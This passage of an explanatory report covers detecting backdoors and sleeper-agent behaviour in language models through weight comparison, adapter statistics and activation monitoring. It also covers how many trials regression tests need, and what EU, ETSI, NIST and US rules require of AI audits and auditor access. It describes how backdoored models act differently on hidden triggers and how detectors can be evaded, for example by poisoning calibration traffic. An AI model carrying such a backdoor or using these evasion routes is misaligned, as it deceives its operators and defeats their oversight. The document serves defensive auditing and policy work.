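The comparison also depends on having a clean base because, as with activation matching, a backdoor that both models share won't show up. Compression adds a small rounding difference to every weight, so an owner who needs a compressed model should compress the trusted original, or at least compare the supplier's version with an original compressed the same way.

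### Can AI agents do the checking?

Microsoft also says that frontier AI agents can spot anomalous weight edits when asked to look for them, and recommends using them as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

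The objection is serious, because saying that agents "can" find an edit could mean they find it every time or one time in ten. It matters less when the original weights are available, because a short program can then list the largest changes and the agent only has to help interpret them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the unmodified original and that no scan can prove a model safe. An agent would be most useful when the original is missing, but its results are also least reliable then.

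An owner could measure the missing false positive and detection rates on their own models by giving the agent a mix of untouched checkpoints and copies that a colleague has altered. If the agent raised no alarm on 59 untouched checkpoints, its false positive rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. The measured detection rate would apply only to edits like the colleague's.

### Finding backdoors that training has spread out

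When a backdoor comes from training rather than direct edits, ranking neurons one by one may show nothing unusual. Several methods instead look for a pattern across the whole update, using the singular values of the matrix of changes, which measure the strength of its separate directions. If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the main direction accounts for 80% of their sum. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for 40%. A simple rule linking a trigger to a response might produce the first pattern, while varied training would produce something closer to the second.

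*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for adapters based on this idea. The detector calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer and combines the 20 numbers into a score. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

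The test used only 50 clean adapters per family, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, or 58 false alarms per 1,000 clean adapters. The poisoned adapters in the test also had the same two triggers as those in the training set, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't adapt to the detector.

Findings differ on which statistics matter. In one set of tests, the overall size of the update was the weakest sign of poisoning, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly in its own test group. It combined measurements from 196 matrices across a smaller model, which may explain the difference. Until someone tests both detectors on the same adapters, an owner should assume that each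 works only on adapters like those its developers used.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference to monitor a deployed fine-tuned model. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then records how closely the model's activations align with each direction on normal traffic. It flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered outputs the first time the trigger appeared, with false positive rates below 1%.

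The method needs no examples of the trigger, and simple reasoning limits its false alarms. If *n* normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were much lower than the guaranteed limit, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs. The range has to come from clean traffic, because if an attacker uses the trigger during calibration, the system may learn to treat it as normal.

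Access to the base model matters here too. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, results ranged from perfect detection to near guessing, depending on the model. They also examined what the strongest directions represented in several public models and found signs of training on emoji use and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An auditor could use such findings to check whether a supplier has fully described its fine-tuning.

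If the training data is also available, an auditor can separate its effects from those of the changed weights. In 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a comparison of this kind that isolated features for both Sleeper Agents behaviours, but it required two checkpoints and the datasets used to train them, which few buyers have.

### How many trials a regression test needs

A regression test checks whether an update has made something worse. For adversarial inputs, the owner runs the same attacks on the old and new versions and compares the success rates. The rates will differ somewhat by chance, so detecting a smaller rise requires more trials.

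Let *p*₁ be the old rate and *p*₂ the higher rate the owner wants to be able to detect. The approximate number of trials for each version is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The value of *z*_α is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The value of *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

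1. (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.
2. 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0295.
3. (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001.
4. 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 is about 2,300.

The old version would then fail about 23 times and the new one about 46. With 200 trials each, the expected counts would be 2 and 4, and a gap of that size often appears by chance.

| Old attack success rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
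| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The better a model resists attacks, the more trials it takes to detect that its failure rate has doubled. Raising the chance of detecting this to 90% increases the 2,300 trials to about 3,100.

The formula assumes independent trials, but if the tester tries each of 100 prompts 23 times, results for the same prompt will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the tester would need 1 + 22 × 0.1 = 3.2 times as many trials, or about 7,400. Using the same prompts on both versions offsets some of this increase, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both. Using more prompts with fewer repetitions helps even more.

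Frequent updates cause two more problems. An owner who tests 52 weekly updates at the 5% level should expect two or three false positives a year even if nothing has changed, so the owner should repeat a positive test before withdrawing the update. Small rises in an attack's success rate can also add up. If the rate climbs from 1% to 2% in five equal steps, detecting the first step would take about 43,000 trials per version. The owner should therefore compare each update with a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

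More trials don't help with a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the prompts.

### Matching the checks to the event

In the table, a check rests on evidence if mathematics or published trials support it, though that support is often limited to particular models and attacks. The other checks are sensible precautions whose benefit nobody has measured well.

| Event | Checks that rest on evidence | Checks that rest on judgement |
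|---|---|---|
| New weights from a supplier | Hashes and signatures; file scans with several tools; a backdoor scan; attack tests; subtraction of the base to show what changed | Deciding whether concentrated changes are malicious; review by AI agents; tests with future dates |
| Fine-tuning | Subtraction of the earlier version; a backdoor scan of the finished model; a regression test | Review of where the data came from and who could alter it |
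| New adapter | Hashes and signatures; file scans; weight statistics, if reference adapters for that model family exist | Attack tests on each combination of adapters in use |
| Compression | Hash of the original file before compressing it | A regression test and backdoor scan of the compressed version |
| New tool or data source | Attack tests with instructions hidden in the new material | Narrower permissions; human approval for risky actions |
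| Newly published attack | The new attack, adapted to the model's own defences | How soon to run it |
| No known change | Hashes each time the server loads the model | How often to repeat the regression test; tests with future dates |

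## What do laws and standards require, and what access do auditors get?

The EU's AI Act requires protection against poisoning and adversarial inputs in some AI systems, and adversarial testing of the most capable models. It does not specify which tests to run or what results are good enough, and the European standard that should supply those details is still a draft. Most backdoor scanners need a model's weights, but the Act gives outside assessors access to them only as a last resort.

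### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act puts its main duties on the provider, the organisation that sells an AI system or puts it into service under its own name. A system counts as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial inputs.

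Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention backdoors, but it covers the most common ways of planting one. It is less clear whether it covers editing the weights after training, because it defines model poisoning as tampering with components "used in training". Its general duty to resist attacks may fill that gap, but only for attacks by "unauthorised third parties". Read literally, that duty doesn't cover a provider who plants a backdoor in its own product, the case Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied.

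*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, whereas Article 15 covers faults and errors in one paragraph and attacks in another. Snow on a stop sign would fall under the first paragraph, and an attacker's sticker under the second. The paper also identifies shortcomings in the provisions.

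Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit its purpose. The Act gives no figures, so one provider might require 60% robust accuracy and another might allow one successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested. A buyer can therefore ask for the threat model and the number of attempts behind that statement.

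In most cases, no outsider has to check the result. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments authorise to assess products, mainly handle regulated products and some biometric systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, adds that even a product with a high-risk AI component doesn't automatically need a notified body.

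### The new dates and the older systems they spare

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

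Many older systems will not have to meet the high-risk duties. For example, if a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, the duties apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether new weights or fine-tuning would count as a significant change, although either can make earlier test results out of date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

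A provider may also be able to meet part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements. A system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration about passwords and software updates would not show whether a model's weights had been poisoned, so buyers should check what it covers.

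Aviation stays under its own law, but when the European Commission writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account. Those requirements don't replace aviation's existing software rules, and they contain nothing as specific as a coverage measure.

### The largest general-purpose models

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

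These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 55 is more explicit about testing than Article 15, but it covers a narrower range of problems. Red-teaming for dangerous answers clearly qualifies as adversarial testing, but it is no substitute for a backdoor scan, which might not qualify. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which makes tampering harder but doesn't reveal tampering that has already happened.

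Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can follow an approved code of practice or show the Commission that they comply in another way. The existing code includes evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions. Confidentiality rules cover results submitted to the Commission, so a customer may never see them.

### The missing standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished AI standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the AI Act. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the duties it covers.

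EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to get this far, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its development work. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Following the standard, even fully, does not give a provider any presumption of compliance with Article 15.

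The standard for attacks is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from May 2026. It has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning and model evasion. Each sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Another clause deals with testing, and its headings include:

- events in the system's life that call for a test
- poisoning resistance
- adversarial testing, including what the attacker is assumed to know
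- red-team testing
- acceptance criteria

The draft is much closer to a usable test plan than Article 15. But none of its headings mentions backdoors, and its sections on poisoning resistance and acceptance criteria are each under a page, which leaves little room for detection rates or limits suited to different kinds of model. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided the technical documentation justifies the choice. Providers could use this exception often, because many scanners transfer poorly to unfamiliar models.

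The draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with a small perturbation, which fits faint noise on a photograph better than a large sticker. It defines model evasion more broadly and treats prompt injection separately.

CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. That would leave the Commission less than eleven months to review and cite the standard before the first high-risk duties begin. Review and citation took about eleven weeks for EN 18286, if the date of 14 October in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* is right. The timetable is therefore feasible, but the whole programme is already late. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counted 18 published documents from the European AI committee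 and 35 in development.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to publish standards sooner by skipping the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The committee then addresses comments from that consultation in the next version. If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, a weakness experts have already pointed out could remain in the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written.

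### ETSI's baseline and NIST's taxonomy

ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the end of a system's life, and covers deep neural networks, including generative AI. It addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The standard is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

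techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to a UK government code of practice. That code requires developers to test models before release and operators to test systems before deployment. It also says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It sets no attack success rate that a system must stay below. techUK noted in December 2025 that ETSI was still developing a specification for assessing whether an organisation complies.

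NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, places no duties on anyone. But it discusses backdoor poisoning explicitly, along with defences such as reconstructing the trigger.

| Document | Does it require testing? | Does it name backdoors? | When must testing happen? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, by law | No, but it names data and model poisoning | Before sale, and during development as appropriate | The provider sets it |
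| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, by law | No | No interval given | No |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes, for providers who use it | Its headings refer to poisoning | At set events in the system's life | It has a clause on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, for organisations that adopt it | It addresses data poisoning | Before release and after major updates | No numerical one |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No, it describes methods | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

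A buyer can write a contract that uses NIST's terms to define the attacks and ETSI's principles to set when testing happens. The buyer can then add the missing numbers, such as a maximum success rate after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker.

### Audits in the United States

American measures have focused on who audits AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

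An audit of an AI developer may not include testing its models. An auditor might confirm that a company has a red-teaming policy, follows it and reports the results to its board, without ever prompting the model. That can uncover careless management but provides little evidence about hidden triggers. A registry can help a buyer find an accountable auditor but doesn't determine what the auditor examines. Anyone relying on such an audit needs to know whether it covered adversarial inputs, backdoor scans and the origin of the training data.

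Timing also limits annual audits. If a developer updates its model every week, an annual audit tests only one version out of 52. The auditor can cover the other 51 only by checking the developer's procedure for testing updates, ideally by repeating some of its tests.

### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
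| Queries only | Red-team the model, repeat known attacks, compare versions, check whether harmless changes alter answers | Most backdoor scans; proof that the public service runs the tested version |
| Queries with probabilities | Search more efficiently for attacks, look for some fixed planted responses | Anything that depends on weights or internal activity |
| Weights | Use gradient attacks, trigger inversion, weight analysis and probes; check file hashes | Changes from the base model, unless the auditor has that too; the source of the training data |
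| Training records | Search for poisoned examples, trace data sources, see who could alter the model | Proof that the records are complete and match the deployed weights |

Training records can matter as much as weights. In Anthropic's blind audit, the one team without access to the training data failed to find the hidden objective. Records can also help auditors detect a poisoned base model, which comparing weights can't expose. But auditors still need the weights, because an employee who edits a finished model leaves no trace in its training data.

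The AI Act gives official assessors some of this access. A notified body can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. National authorities can get documentation and data, and they can get source code under similar conditions. The Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means.

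Giving assessors access to a model's weights only after other methods have failed is poorly suited to detecting backdoors, though it makes sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets. A backdoored model would give the same clean answers as a safe one, so even thousands of them wouldn't show that querying the model had failed. An assessor would have to argue from the start that queries are insufficient for finding backdoors.

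The provider may not have the weights either. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's online model is responsible for the tool's resistance to model poisoning, but it can't scan the model. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union added breaches of this rule to the Act's list of finable offences in 2026. This gives the provider some leverage, though a supplier could still argue that documents and test reports are enough.

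### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than the ability to query a model. An auditor who can only send queries sees a tiny sample of the model's behaviour and has little basis for predicting the rest. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, and can learn that a model failed without learning why.

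White-box access lets auditors use gradients to build stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune a copy of it. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results, which auditors can use to decide where to look.

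Attackers who couldn't see inside Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had much less success than those who could, which supports giving auditors access to a model's internals when they test for attacks. The case for that access is even stronger for backdoors, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no practical number of queries can reveal some of them.

Other evidence favours black-box testing. Participants in the Gray Swan competition got all 22 models to break their rules without seeing any weights, and the automated auditor in *AuditBench* did best with black-box tools. These findings are compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because finding a failure is easier than ruling one out. Black-box access is often enough to show that a model is unsafe, but an audit meant to support a claim of safety needs more, and even full access can't rule out every backdoor.

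Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used. The meaning of "no backdoor found" depends heavily on whether the auditor tried 10,000 prompts or scanned the weights with access to the training data.

### Security, secrecy and possible compromises

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before sharing model weights or training records with auditors. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's input filters, fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and search it for adversarial inputs without time limits. Training records may reveal trade secrets, personal data or copyrighted material. Each outside copy also gives attackers another place to break in, and an audit firm may have weaker security than the developer.

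Auditors can do much of their work without taking a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, including interfaces that let an auditor run white-box methods remotely, secure sites where auditors work under supervision, and confidentiality agreements. Limiting how much data can leave the secure system makes theft much harder. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, so copying it at one megabyte a day would take almost 44 years. An auditor could still export a list of suspicious phrases within a single day's limit.

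TrojAI's blind tests, in which NIST ran research teams' scanners on hidden models, show another workable arrangement. A developer could similarly run an auditor's scanner on secret weights. Because the developer controls the computer and could load a clean model, the auditor has to compare the file's hash with that of the model serving customers. The auditor may also need more than a score, since a person reading the full output may notice a backdoor that the scanner didn't flag, as happened with some of the backdoors Microsoft's scanner missed.

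Supervised work on site allows that kind of follow-up. An auditor who finds a strange phrase can test variations, examine the model's internal activity and ask to see the relevant training data. This is slower and more expensive, and a developer who chooses the tools and watches every query may learn to prepare for the audit. The auditor's contract should therefore protect the right to choose tests without notice and to report unfavourable results.

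In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and check updates as they happen, which an annual visit can't do. But being embedded doesn't guarantee access to weights or training records. Long contact with the developer's staff may also make evaluators less independent, especially if the developer pays them and can end the arrangement.
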